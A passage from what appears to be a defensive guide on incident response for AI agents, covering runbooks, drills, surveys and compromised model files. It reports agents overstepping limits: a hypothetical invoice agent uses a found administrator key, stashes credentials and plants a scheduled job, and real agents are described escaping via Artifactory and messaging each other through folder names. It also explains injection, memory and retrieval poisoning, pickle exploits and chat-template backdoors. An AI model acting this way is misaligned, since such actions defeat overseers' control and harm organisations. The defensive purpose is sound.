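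In a separate table, CoSAI assigns the work of taking a model offline to an AI engineer, makes the incident commander accountable, and has legal and compliance staff advise. A team that took this literally could spend the first half hour trying to reach a lawyer. If a stop is authorised in advance, the lawyers can advise while the team is writing the runbook. OWASP leaves the decision on a rollback or emergency shutdown to a model governance lead, who in a small company is probably unavailable at 3 a.m. Microsoft has a more practical rule, under which the commander needs clear authority and input from experts but doesn't have to be the leading expert. The on-call engineer can therefore take command until someone else arrives.

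OWASP rates an incident's severity by scoring it from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions and using the highest score. This works better than an average, because an incident that scored 4 for exposed data, 2 for lost function and 1 on the other three would average 1.8 and look minor, even if the data were medical records. Microsoft cautions that no scheme replaces judgement, because a wrong answer about medicine is much more serious than a wrong answer about trivia.

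OWASP also gives example time limits for the most severe incidents: 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. Fifteen minutes is realistic if the on-call engineer can suspend an agent without asking for approval. Four hours is far too short for an intrusion like the one in July, after which Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. A team held to that limit would be tempted to declare its systems clean before it had finished checking them.

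Japan's AI Safety Institute has the most developed proposal for what to stop. It treats an agent's outside connections, its modules and its ability to write to memory as separate units that responders can switch off one at a time. It also recommends a separate control channel that keeps working when the agent misbehaves. Switching off only the faulty unit keeps more of the business running, but responders rarely know which unit is at fault in the first few minutes. A runbook should therefore have them suspend the whole run first and narrow the stop later.

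The frameworks differ on when to collect evidence. CoSAI calls for forensic copies, including model weights, before containment, while Microsoft puts stopping the harm ahead of investigating it. Microsoft's order is safer while harm continues, because copying a large model can take several minutes. Even then, a responder can usually take one minute to export a list of open sessions first.

The largest gap is in handling agents that cause harm without an attacker. CoSAI lists "Rogue Agentic AI" as a type of incident, with the mild example of an agent that closes a curtain when someone says thanks. But all six of its sample playbooks are written for attacks. The playbook for injected instructions first checks whether software has detected an injection, and ends if it hasn't. If PocketOS had used this playbook, the workflow would have ended there without alerting anyone.

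OWASP's definition of an AI incident includes failures without an attacker. Its opening example is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer. But OWASP's guidance for particular events covers only attacks on AI systems, supply chains and model providers. The Japanese guide's agent scenario also starts with a planted instruction, and Microsoft mentions agents only in its closing lines. The gap is partly explained by timing, since CoSAI and OWASP were writing a year before the Hugging Face intrusion, but a team still has to write its own runbook for failures without an attacker.

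### First actions for six kinds of incident

The right first action depends on where the harmful behaviour comes from and what can carry it on.

| Incident | First action | Save first | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Suspend the session and block the page, email or file that carried them | The full prompt and a copy of the source | Blocking a user when the text came from a document |
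| Poisoned memory or retrieval data | Stop the system reading from or writing to the affected store | A copy of the store and its change history | Restarting the agent, which then reloads the poisoned records |
| Compromised model artifact | Stop all machines from loading it, and isolate those that already have | The files and their digests | Replacing the files while code from them is still running |
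| Leaked data | Block the route out and revoke any leaked credentials | The outputs and a list of recipients | Deleting the conversation before listing what it contained |
| Harmful outputs at scale | Filter or switch off the affected feature | Prompts, outputs and model version | Waiting until someone can reproduce the failure |
| Agent outside its scope | Suspend the run, then revoke the credentials it used | The agent's context and open sessions | Assuming that its scripts stopped when it did |

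In CoSAI's sample playbook, the response to injected instructions depends on how they got in. If a user typed them, the response is to quarantine that user's session. If they came from a web page, it is to filter or re-rank the retrieved material, and if they were in the agent's own configuration, it is to take the agent offline.

Poisoned memory is harder to contain because the attacker may be long gone. CoSAI describes a research attack called MINJA, which needs no special access. The attacker sends ordinary-looking queries that lead an agent to store faulty reasoning about, say, a particular patient. When a doctor later asks about that patient, the agent retrieves and follows that reasoning. Suspending the doctor's session would leave the bad records in place, so the team has to isolate them, find out what else they influenced and remove them.

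Poisoned retrieval data can also be hard to detect from the answers. In Poison-RAG, another attack that CoSAI describes, the attacker changes only the tags on items in a recommendation system. This is enough to push popular items down the rankings, and standard relevance measures don't reveal it. Comparing the retrieval store with an earlier copy is therefore a better check than reading a few answers.

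If a compromised model runs on the organisation's own machines, OWASP advises disabling its connections and disconnecting its server from the production network. The organisation may also need to recall other copies. A customer can't isolate a model that runs at a provider, so OWASP recommends cutting the connection and replacing the associated keys. For data leaks, the runbook should include a step to record when the team learned of the leak, because legal deadlines may start then.

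When an AI system produces harmful outputs at scale, someone has to read them, and ordinary runbooks tend to overlook the effect on that person. Microsoft warns that days of exposure to violent or exploitative material can harm responders and impair their judgement. It recommends scheduled breaks and structured handovers, which a runbook can include as timed steps.

Responders often can't tell these incidents apart at first. An agent that copies a database could be following planted text, using a poisoned memory or acting on its own initiative. Responders should start with the runbook for the behavior they observed, in this case an agent acting outside its scope, and open another if they find a cause the first doesn't cover.

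### A worked runbook for an agent using someone else's credential

A hypothetical company with 400 employees uses an agent to match supplier invoices to payments overnight. The agent has one credential of its own, which lets it read the invoice database. This runbook applies if the agent uses any other credential.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The invoice agent tries to log in with a credential outside its approved list |
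| Severity test | Severe if the credential can change data, create credentials or reach another organisation, or if nobody can tell by minute 15; otherwise moderate |
| Owner and deputy | Security engineer on call; platform engineer on call |
| Authority granted in advance | The owner may suspend any internal agent, cut its network access and revoke any credential it could have used. If payments depend on the credential, the duty manager decides; after 5 minutes without an answer, the owner does. Only the head of security may approve a restart |
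| Conditions for restoring service | Exposed credentials no longer work; the machine is a clean rebuild; the agent can reach no credential but its own; the monitor catches a simulated repeat |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the agent's model, tools or permissions |

The remaining fields are in the timed steps.

| Deadline | Who acts | Save first | Action | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
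| Minute 1 | Program | Nothing; logs already go to a separate store | Suspend the run without erasing its machine, and page the owner | Run still active at minute 2: cut the machine's network access |
| Minute 5 | Owner | Nothing | Take command and call in the deputy | No answer: page the deputy. Still none by minute 10: the program suspends all internal agents |
| Minute 10 | Owner | The credential's open sessions, for 2 minutes at most | Revoke the credential and end its sessions | An employee says they supplied it: revoke it anyway and review the permission in the morning |
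| Minute 15 | Owner | Nothing | Apply the severity test | Severe: phone the head of security. Moderate: keep the run suspended and continue in the morning after the log search |
| Minute 20 | Deputy | The agent's context and memory | Search the logs for other runs that used the credential | Another run used it, or the logs have gaps: suspend all internal agents |
| Hour 1 | Head of security | A list of the data and systems the agent reached | Tell the agent's business owner | Personal data: tell the privacy officer. Another organisation's system: phone that organisation |
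| Hour 4 | Deputy | A snapshot of the machine | Look for scripts, accounts and scheduled jobs, then rebuild the machine | Leftovers on other machines: rebuild those too |
| Hour 8 | Owner | Notes and decisions so far | Hand over to a rested commander | Nobody rested is available: call in outside help |
| Hour 12 | Agent's developer | Nothing; use copies | Replay the run with simulated tools | Planted text caused it: open the runbook for injected instructions |
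| Hour 24 | Head of security | The test results | Decide whether the agent returns | Any condition unmet: it stays off for another 24 hours |

If the credential could give access to the company's chat, the team should talk somewhere else. OWASP suggests preparing a second channel outside the organisation's own systems, such as Signal.

Suppose that at 22:00 the agent can't open an archive of old invoices. It finds a backup administrator's key in a forgotten configuration file and logs in with it. The program suspends the run 20 seconds later, and the security engineer answers the page at minute 4.

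She finds two open sessions under the key, one from the agent's machine and one from the nightly backup job. Revoking the key will make the backup fail, but payments don't depend on it, so she doesn't need to ask anyone. She exports the list of sessions and revokes the key at minute 8. She rates the incident severe because the key could be used to delete backups.

At minute 19 the platform engineer discovers that another run of the same agent had used the key an hour earlier. The trigger missed it because that run logged in through a shared gateway, and the log recorded the gateway's name. The run had also saved the key and two other credentials in a folder that all the company's agents can read. The security engineer suspends every agent and revokes the two other credentials. If she had stopped only the run that raised the alarm, another agent could have taken them from the folder.

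By the end of the first hour, responders know from the logs that the agent read 2,300 invoices, some containing the bank details of self-employed suppliers, and deleted nothing. The head of security phones the privacy officer. At hour 3 the platform engineer finds that the earlier run created a scheduled job that tries to reopen the archive every hour. The job has failed each time since minute 8. He copies it, removes it and rebuilds the machine.

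The day commander takes over at 06:00 with a note that separates what the team knows, what it suspects and what it is doing about each. Microsoft recommends the same separation for updates to stakeholders.

The agent's developer then replays the run 200 times with the original invoices and 200 times with harmless test invoices, each time with a locked archive and a dummy key within reach. The agent uses the key in 31 runs with the original invoices and 29 with the test invoices, so text planted in the invoices probably wasn't the cause. After she adds an instruction to stop and report any failed access, the agent uses the key in 2 of 200 runs. At that rate, an agent that met a locked archive every night would still use a key about four times a year, so the company has to remove stray credentials from everything the agent can read.

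At hour 24, the old credentials no longer work, the rebuilt machine is clean, and the monitor detects a simulated login through the gateway. But the team has searched only half of the shared storage for stray credentials. The head of security lets the other agents return with access only to the searched folders. The invoice agent needs the unsearched folders, so it stays off, and two accountants match invoices by hand for another day.

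### Which steps a program can carry out

In this runbook, a program acts without a person only in the first two minutes, and again if nobody has answered by minute 10. A step is safe to automate if the program can check the trigger, the action is easy to reverse and a false alarm does little damage. Suspending a run, blocking a single response, copying a log and paging someone all meet these conditions.

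OWASP gives several examples of automated responses. If more than 50 requests from one network address fail content checks within ten minutes, a program quarantines the API key and notifies the person on call. If a large model file starts to leave the network, the program blocks outbound traffic. Teams need to adjust such limits to their own conditions, since an office of 500 people may share one network address and could produce 50 failed checks on a busy morning.

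Another of OWASP's examples automates too much for some systems. When a model's output contains text that looks like a credential, the program blocks the response and replaces the credential. Blocking the response does little harm. But the text could be a dummy key from a manual, and replacing a real key can break every program that shares it, so a person should decide whether to replace shared keys. People should also speak to outside organisations, approve deletions, decide when service resumes, and judge severity when it depends on who could get hurt.

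A team can put automated and manual steps in one file. CoSAI describes CACAO, an OASIS standard for playbooks that software can read, which can include conditions, loops and parallel steps. An action can contain a command for a program or an instruction for a person. In CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned training data, a program scans the dataset for anomalies, and then a person reviews the scores and judges whether poisoning is likely. CACAO also supports digital signatures, which are important because an attacker who could edit the playbook could delete the step that would stop the attack.

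Teams should test CoSAI's samples before relying on them. Five of the six use a step type called "decision", which is missing from CoSAI's own list of CACAO step types. Software that follows the standard strictly would probably reject those five.

Japan's AI Safety Institute would automate much more with an "Incident Judge", an AI system that infers the cause of an incident, chooses the smallest sufficient stop and learns from the result. In one imagined scenario, the response ends before any person intervenes. The concept has no test results, and a judge that infers the wrong cause would stop the wrong part. Until there is good evidence that it works, such a system should be able to widen a stop but not to narrow or lift one.

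### Incidents that nobody foresaw

Runbooks cover only incidents that someone has imagined. OpenAI probably has no runbook for agents that leave each other messages in folder names. The Japanese guide says that AI systems change while they operate, so a fixed response may shut down too much. A responder may also choose the wrong runbook, or find none that fits and do nothing.

Defining triggers by what an agent has done, rather than how it did it, solves part of this problem. A runbook writer could have included a rule about agents gaining administrator access without foreseeing the message board. If OpenAI's monitoring had been able to detect that access, the rule would have applied on 26 June, nine days before responders opened a security incident.

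An organisation also needs a general runbook for incidents that no specific runbook covers. A responder could turn to it after searching for a matching runbook for five minutes without finding one. The responder then suspends the activity, takes command and calls specialists from a list, without having to classify the incident first. Some of these calls will be unnecessary, but Microsoft considers the harm from escalating too early minor compared with the harm from escalating too late.

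OpenAI's plan after the July intrusion follows similar reasoning. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developer intended, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

- Severity triggers define which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires.
- An escalation route covers both alerts from monitors and reports from employees.
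- Ownership rules name the teams that must take part. OpenAI says that recognising such behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model after its initial training.
- Decision rights settle who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, impose other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart.

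Training runs will have their own thresholds. Depending on severity, OpenAI would contain the behaviour immediately, correct it during the run or correct it before the next one.

These rules would probably have changed the response on 27 June. The planned triggers cover what the responders found, so the on-call staff would have had to escalate even if they believed the hacking was part of the test. An alignment specialist might also have recognised why the messages mattered.

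But the August report describes work in progress. It doesn't set out the severity levels, specify which role holds each decision right or give deadlines for decisions, apart from the 30-minute rule for pausing. Decision rights also have to cover cases where a program fails, such as the automatic stop that didn't happen in September. In the invoice runbook, a second control cuts the machine's network access if the run is still active at minute 2, and the owner can stop the agent by hand without first finding out why the program didn't stop it.

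## Testing whether the response is fast enough

The time limits in a runbook are guesses until someone measures how long the steps take. In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine. If a team needs 10 minutes to understand an alert, 5 to decide and 4 to act, it has 10 minutes left to detect the intruder and get someone to answer the page, and most teams don't know whether they can do that at night.

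### Five times to measure

| What to measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging someone at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | First suspicious event | A person answers | Hugging Face's weekend alerts paged nobody |
| Halting every run of one type | Someone orders the halt | The last run takes its last action | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, but found a related model still running on 29 July |
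| Rotating all credentials | The team decides to rotate | The last old credential fails | Hugging Face had begun a wider rotation by 16 July, three days after cutting the agents' access |
| Agreeing on one timeline | Analysis begins | The team has a timeline it would give a regulator | About a day at Hugging Face |
| Rebuilding from clean images | The team decides to rebuild | The system passes its checks | OpenAI had a new Artifactory running in five and a half hours, but agents got out through it within two days |

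The one-day figure comes from a panel discussion summarised in SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, which adds that the same work once took three or four days. Hugging Face itself claims the work took hours, so a day is the safer benchmark.

Before recording a response as complete, the team should check the network logs for remaining activity, because a control panel may show that every run has stopped while one continues under another name. The team should report the slowest result as well as the average. If five test pages take 4, 5, 5, 6 and 70 minutes to reach someone, the average is 18 minutes, but in the slowest case an intruder would have had over an hour before anyone was alerted.

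### The nine SANS questions

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face held a debrief in which security leaders asked about 90 questions. SANS used the debrief to write nine questions for other organisations, grouped here by the capability they test.

| Capability | What SANS asks |
|---|---|
| Noticing an attack | Would a slow attack that started in the early hours of a Saturday page someone within 60 minutes? |
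| Reconstructing it | How long would one reliable timeline take if a weekend produced more evidence than the team usually reviews in a quarter? If the model provider refused the data, could the team switch to a model it controls without a new purchase? |
| Controlling access | What has a randomly chosen service account (one used by a program) done in the last 90 days, and what can it reach? How long would it take to rotate every credential? Do the limits on the organisation's agents really constrain them? |
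| Proving integrity | Could the team prove that nobody had tampered with its artifacts? |
| Coping with outside or simultaneous incidents | Does the response plan cover a vendor's test that breaks in? Has the team rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week? |

SANS says each question has an answer that a team can time. That is true of about five of them, but the question about limits on agents, for example, requires testing whether an agent can get past those limits. None of the questions covers how quickly an organisation can halt its own agents, probably because they came from the victim's debrief. Any company that runs agents should add that question.

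SANS links the questions to courses it sells and describes the result as a directional self-check, not an audit. A team can also overrate itself on all nine questions, which is harder to do in a timed drill.

### Three drills with pass marks

The one-hour limit in the first drill is from SANS. The other marks are starting points that a team should adjust to its own systems.

| Drill | Set-up | Pass mark |
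|---|---|---|
| Night page | A tester creates six harmless but suspicious events on three systems, starting at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | Someone answers a page within 60 minutes of the first event |
| Credential rotation | The team replaces every credential for one production system | Within 4 hours, all the old credentials fail and no service has been down for more than 10 minutes |
| Timeline | Two analysts separately reconstruct a planted intrusion from a large set of logs, without using a hosted model | Within 24 hours, both identify the first access, the systems reached and the credentials exposed |

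In the night drill, no single event should be severe enough to page anyone, because the drill tests whether the software connects the events. The on-call engineer shouldn't know about the drill in advance, but one manager should, so that nobody reports it to the police as a real attack. The one-hour limit for an answer is generous, since it is about twice the average breakout time. A harder version spreads the events over three days and requires an answer within 10 minutes of the last event.

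Even ten passes in a row would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the page fails less than about 26 percent of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Drills that take little effort should therefore run often. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work, and a smaller company could schedule a simpler version.

The credential drill shows where a full rotation would be slow. Suppose a company has 600 credentials and a script can replace 540 of them in an hour. The other 60 each take half an hour to replace manually, so three engineers would need 10 hours. Making the script faster would barely help, but automating half of the manual replacements would save 5 hours.

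The timeline drill works because the tester knows what happened. The tester should include some false log entries and fail any timeline that repeats one as fact. If the analysts rely on a fallback model, the drill also shows whether that model can handle malicious code.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's list of actions

In its July post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance set out what security leaders should do over the following three months.

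| When | Recommended actions |
|---|---|
| This week | Form a response team for AI agents with an executive owner. List the agents that can run code, hold credentials, keep memory or reach the internet. Block outbound connections by default and set up an independent shutdown for the riskiest. Reduce standing credentials. Confirm that logs capture all agent activity |
| This month | Introduce detection that connects activity across agents, accounts and systems. Check that a model, including an open-weight fallback, can analyse malicious code. Test rapid recovery from clean images |
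| This quarter | Run a tabletop exercise. Issue an interim standard on agent identities, spending limits and evidence retention. Include agents in the normal management of access, identities and changes |

The paper's editors are Gadi Evron of Knostic, which sells security software for AI, and David B. Cross of the software company Atlassian. Its ten authors include Knostic's technology chief; Rob T. Lee of SANS; two people from the Alliance; and Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA. More than 50 other security leaders contributed.

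The Cloud Security Alliance's paper draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's responders, public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI, and a meeting on 23 July that nearly 700 security chiefs attended. Its lessons come mainly from the victim's side because it was released four days after the meeting, about a month before OpenAI published its account of the warnings it had missed.

Several authors have something to sell. The Alliance's download page advertises a related course, and Lee, in a post for the SANS Institute, told readers to discount his enthusiasm because he was an author. The detection system is the recommendation most likely to require a new product, while blocking connections and removing old credentials mostly take staff time. IANS, a security research and advisory company, independently recommends several of the same controls in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging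 Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), which advises companies to restrict agents' access, compare their activity across sessions and define when unexpected behaviour becomes an incident.

The list is sensible, but a large company may struggle to find all its agents in a week, and "rapid recovery" can't be tested until it has a number attached. The order is also debatable. Rich Mogull, another co-author, told the SANS panel to begin with the one to three most important groups of applications, strengthen the boundaries around them and add decoys. That is more realistic for a company that can't do everything at once.

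### A tabletop exercise with two incidents

In a tabletop exercise, participants explain what they would do as a facilitator announces events. The Alliance's suggested scenarios include an attack by an autonomous agent, an attack on someone else by the organization's own agent, a model that refuses forensic work, simultaneous breaches and a surge in token use. A hypothetical software company could combine them like this.

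| Time in the scenario | The facilitator announces | The team has to |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:00 | An intruder's agent is copying the customer database with a stolen key | Revoke the key and name a commander |
| 02:20 | A cloud provider phones to say that one of the company's test agents is running commands on its servers | Name a second commander, halt every run of that type and tell the provider what it knows |
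| 03:00 | The hosted model refuses to analyse the intruder's code | Switch to the fallback model |
| 03:40 | The company's AI account reaches its spending limit | Find out whether an intruder or the company's own software used the tokens |
| 04:30 | A script left by the test agent contacts the provider again | Cut its network access and update the provider |
| 06:00 | Both commanders ask for the same cloud engineer | Decide which incident comes first |

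The test agent should have no attacker behind it. IANS recommends exercises of this kind, in which an agent pursues a legitimate goal in an unintended way. The facilitator shouldn't reveal at the start that there is no attacker, because part of the test is whether the team stops the agent before finding an explanation for its behavior.

The second incident tests whether the company relies on one person. Suppose each incident needs a decision every 15 minutes, and each decision takes the commander 10 minutes. One incident then takes 40 minutes of the commander's time every hour. Two incidents take 80 minutes, so a single commander falls 20 minutes further behind each hour.

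A discussion can't measure how fast a team responds, because saying "we revoke the key" takes a few seconds however long revoking it takes. The facilitator should sometimes stop the discussion and make the team act. The team could page the real on-call phone, halt 20 dummy runs and give the fallback model a sample of malicious code. An answer such as "we would escalate" should count only if the person giving it can name whom they would phone and that contact picks up.

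Lee told the panel that teams should also rehearse against a quiet attacker, using models without their usual safeguards. The agents in July were noisy because nobody had told them to be stealthy, so the suggestion is reasonable. But several of the year's intrusions began when companies ran such models in tests they believed were isolated. Most teams would be safer simulating a quiet attacker by replaying recorded activity slowly.

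### Whether exercises make a response faster

The evidence that exercises reveal problems is stronger than the evidence that they save time. Much of it comes from health emergencies. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, included 15 studies, one of which drew lessons from 31 tabletop exercises using participants' self-evaluations, debriefs and reports written afterwards. In *Effect of a Tabletop Program for Training Emerging Infectious Disease Responses*, nurses knew significantly more after an exercise than before it. Neither result shows that anyone would respond faster, and hospital staff face different problems from people trying to stop software.

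*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* reviews a tabletop programme whose participants said it had exposed major gaps, though two hours was too short. It also includes a 2018 Irish study that warned against overly ambitious exercises, because testing too many parts of a response can distract from the main task. This is a good reason for a team to rehearse two incidents separately before combining them. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* notes that experts recommend tabletop exercises before more complicated practical ones.

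A company can collect its own evidence by repeating a drill. If the time to halt all dummy runs falls from 50 minutes to 12 over six drills, the team has improved at that drill. To check that the team hasn't memorised the answer, the tester can change the type of run, the person on call or the control that fails. A drill with the automatic stop switched off would probably have exposed the confusion that let OpenAI's agent continue for more than two hours on 20 September.

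### How many organisations have tested a response

The most relevant survey is by ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security staff. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) gives the worldwide results, and SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) gives the European results. Williams's *Cyber teams unready for major attack, Sygnia finds* (2026) reports a broader survey by Sygnia, an incident response company.

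| Survey | Sample | Sponsor's interest | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISACA, worldwide | More than 3,400 audit, security, privacy and technology professionals | Sells AI credentials and training | 12% have a documented AI shutdown process that someone tests regularly; 56% don't know how long a halt would take |
| ISACA, Europe | 681 professionals | The same | 59% don't know how long a halt would take; 21% say half an hour or less |
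| Sygnia | More than 600 senior security decision-makers | Sells incident response services | 99% have a response plan; 73% don't consider themselves fully ready for a major attack |

The 12 percent figure is from ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. In an earlier release, ISACA (2026) reported that 32 percent of respondents believed they could halt an AI system within an hour. At least 20 percent must therefore believe this without having a regularly tested process.

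These are opinions rather than measured times. An auditor may not know how long a halt takes even if the engineers do, so 56 percent probably overstates how many organisations would not know what to do in an incident. But people may exaggerate how often their employer tests its plans. All three sets of results predate the July intrusion, which may have prompted more testing.

Sygnia's survey concerns cyberattacks in general. According to TechTarget's *The incident response mistake 73% of leaders make*, organisations with a plan mainly lack authority agreed in advance and rehearsed escalation. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), which quotes the security chief of the backup company Keepit, found a similar gap in recovery. About 90 percent of organisations had evaluated a large-scale data recovery at least once, but 52 percent of respondents doubted that their recovery plans covered AI agents.

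### Where a small team can start

SANS advises small teams to rent access to a suitable model for investigations rather than buy their own graphics processors. It also suggests using software that works with any model and approving the purchase before an incident. Protocol SIFT, a free framework, connects AI agents to more than 200 investigation tools, though it is still a proof of concept. Renting a model means sending evidence to another company, so the team should agree with the provider on how it will handle that evidence. The team should also test whether the model refuses to process attack data.

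SANS calls this the least expensive capability on its list, but paging the on-call responder as a test costs almost nothing and should come first. If nobody answers at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a better forensic model won't help until Monday. The next test is to halt every agent of one type. After that, the team can place a few decoy credentials and rotate the real ones for the most important system.

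A team that works 40 hours a week leaves its agents unattended for the other 128 hours, or 76 percent of the time. If it can't arrange for someone to answer pages at night, it can run its riskiest agents only during working hours, or have a program suspend them whenever a page goes unanswered for 10 minutes.

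## How a downloaded model can be compromised

Drills mostly prepare a team for an intruder who has to break in, but an organisation can also let an attacker in by downloading a model whose files someone has altered. The agents that took over Hugging Face's clusters in July 2026 apparently did not alter its public models. Attackers don't need that kind of access, however, because anyone with an account can publish a model on the hub.

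### The files in a model artifact

A model artifact is the set of files that make up a distributed model. A hub keeps them in a repository, a folder with a history of its changes.

| Part | What it does | Can it run code? | What an altered version could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into an output | Yes in the pickle format, no in safetensors or GGUF | Give different answers when a hidden trigger appears |
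| Configuration | Describes the model's structure and how to load it | Not itself, but it can direct software to code in the repository | Load the attacker's code |
| Tokenizer | Converts text into the numbers the model processes, and back | Normally no | Make the model receive or produce different words |
| Prompt template | Arranges instructions and messages into the text the model reads | Yes, but usually only to handle text | Add instructions the user never sees |
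| Loading code | Builds the model in memory | Yes | Anything the user's account can do |

The right response depends on whether the file ran code or only changed the model's behaviour. If it ran code, the attacker may control the machine, and deleting the model won't remove them. If it only changed the model's behaviour, the damage is limited to what the model wrote and what its tools did, though an agent's tools can do a lot.

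### Why loading a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, such as trained models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild those objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three kinds of instruction that an attacker can misuse. An import instruction fetches a function by name, an invocation instruction calls it with values from the file, and an alteration instruction changes an object that already exists.

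A legitimate file uses these instructions to rebuild the model's layers, but a malicious file can use them to fetch and call a function that runs operating-system commands. The commands run while the file is loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened it, so the damage can be complete before anyone uses the model.

Safetensors, a newer format, contains no instructions, so the loading software has nothing to execute. A safetensors file lists the model's tensors (the arrays of numbers that hold the weights) with their sizes and positions, then stores the numbers. The software also rejects a file that its tensors don't fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. This prevents an attacker from adding a hidden program at the end. GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, also stores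 weights as data, but the software that loads it ignores anything after the last tensor.

Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Some loaders reduce the risk by allowing only functions on an approved list, but they also block some harmless models. One of these loaders, PickleBall, failed to load 51 of 252 harmless models in a test.

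### Code outside the weights file

Choosing safetensors protects only the weights file, and some models also need Python code from their repository. In Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, a setting called trust_remote_code controls whether that code may run, and it is off by default (The Hacker News, *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code*, 2026).

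A user who turns the setting on runs whatever the publisher wrote. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model that an AI agent published on 24 November 2026. The model's configuration directed the loading software to a program that stole credentials. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and posted the agent's keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog, which discovered them, found no real victim.

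Leaving the setting off did not always help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the security company Zafran found that Diffusers checked a repository's configuration in one request and downloaded the files in another. If the publisher changed the configuration in between, the library ran code it had never checked.

The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds and existed only on a computer's first download of the model, but an attacker could still exploit it if the model was popular. If 100,000 computers a day download a model for the first time, an average of about 0.35 of them are in the gap at any moment, so an attacker who made the change three times could expect to catch one. Other variants needed no timing. Hugging Face fixed Diffusers on 1 May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Hugging Face's transformers library, which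 the company's security team has acknowledged.

### Points of attack from training to use

An attacker can intervene at several points before a model reaches its user. The last column gives the strongest evidence from the cases in this section and the July intrusion.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plants documents that a developer later trains on | Experiments |
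| Publisher's account | Replaces files in the genuine repository | Stolen hub credentials in use, but no altered model |
| Repository name | Publishes under a look-alike or abandoned name | Look-alikes in use |
| File on a hub or mirror | Changes it after people have checked it | In use, by the repository's own publisher |
| Conversion or compressed copy | Alters the template or weights while repackaging the model | Altered templates in use |

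An attacker can use a stolen account to replace a model, so a user can do everything right and still get the attacker's file. Credentials for these accounts are not hard to find, since OpenAI's agents came across working ones online in both May and July. A read-only credential would not let an attacker replace a model.

Reused names cause a similar problem. Suppose a publisher deletes its account and the hub lets someone else register the name. Any program that still requests the model by its old name will download the new owner's files, even though the user's organisation has changed nothing.

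A publisher can also change a file after its users have tested it. Düzgün found that an account called Mir2k had uploaded two GGUF models with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. Once started, the program would give an attacker remote control of the computer. On 26 November 2026, at most four days after the uploads, the account changed both models' templates so that they began every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if a user copied and ran it.

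ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the program but not the command, so a team that tested the models' answers on 25 November would have seen nothing wrong. Removing a model from one site may not remove it from others. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled these models and three from another account, but that a related copy was still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

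### Altered copies and poisoned templates

Most developers release their models at full precision, which makes the files too large for many computers. Volunteers then publish compressed versions, often in the GGUF format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026. A user of one of these files has to trust whoever converted it as well as the original developer, and a signature on the original weights would not cover the converted copy.

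The easiest part to alter is the prompt template, also called a chat template, which is a small program that runs every time someone uses the model. Fogel and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added fewer than ten lines to the template. The added lines checked the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it appeared, put a hidden instruction ahead of the rest of the conversation.

In tests of this attack on 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90 percent to 15 percent when the trigger was present and did not measurably change when it was absent. In a test with agents, the hidden instruction took control in 61 and 69 percent of cases for two models and 19 percent for a third. Filters that inspect messages and retrieved documents missed the instruction because the template adds it after they have run.

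The team also uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, where they passed the security scans. The researchers later removed the models and told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Some of the researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells AI security and so has a commercial interest in the findings, but attackers have since used the same method. Three of the models Düzgün found had templates with instructions for coding agents to download and run a script when a trigger phrase appears. According to ThreatRoundup, the phrase is "What is", which is common enough to affect almost any user.

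Hubs could do more to check templates. The 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, which one person could read in about 13 working weeks at ten minutes each. A program could then flag any new template for review. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing each template with the original developer's. That would catch their attack, but it would also flag templates that many organisations have customised for good reasons.

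### The fake OpenAI privacy filter

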